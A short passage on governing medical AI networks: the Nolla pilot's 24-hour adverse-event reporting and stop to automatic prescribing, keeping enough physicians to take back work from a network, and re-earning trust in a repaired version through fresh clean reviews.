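In the Nolla pilot, the company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. Automatic prescribing then stops and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This is a broad response to what might be an isolated error, but it does little harm because patients can still get treatment while physicians investigate.

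A hospital can stop using a network after a serious failure only if enough physicians are available to take over. A hospital that has replaced most of its radiologists may be unable to stop. Before a hospital reduces physicians' checks on the network, it should therefore make sure that it will keep enough staff to take over, and have them practise doing so.

A repair does not immediately restore the old level of reliance, because the repaired network is a new version. If the hospital previously required 500 clean reviews for scans of patients with pacemakers, it should normally require 500 again. It might accept fewer if the supplier finds the cause of the fault and independent tests confirm that the repair removed it.
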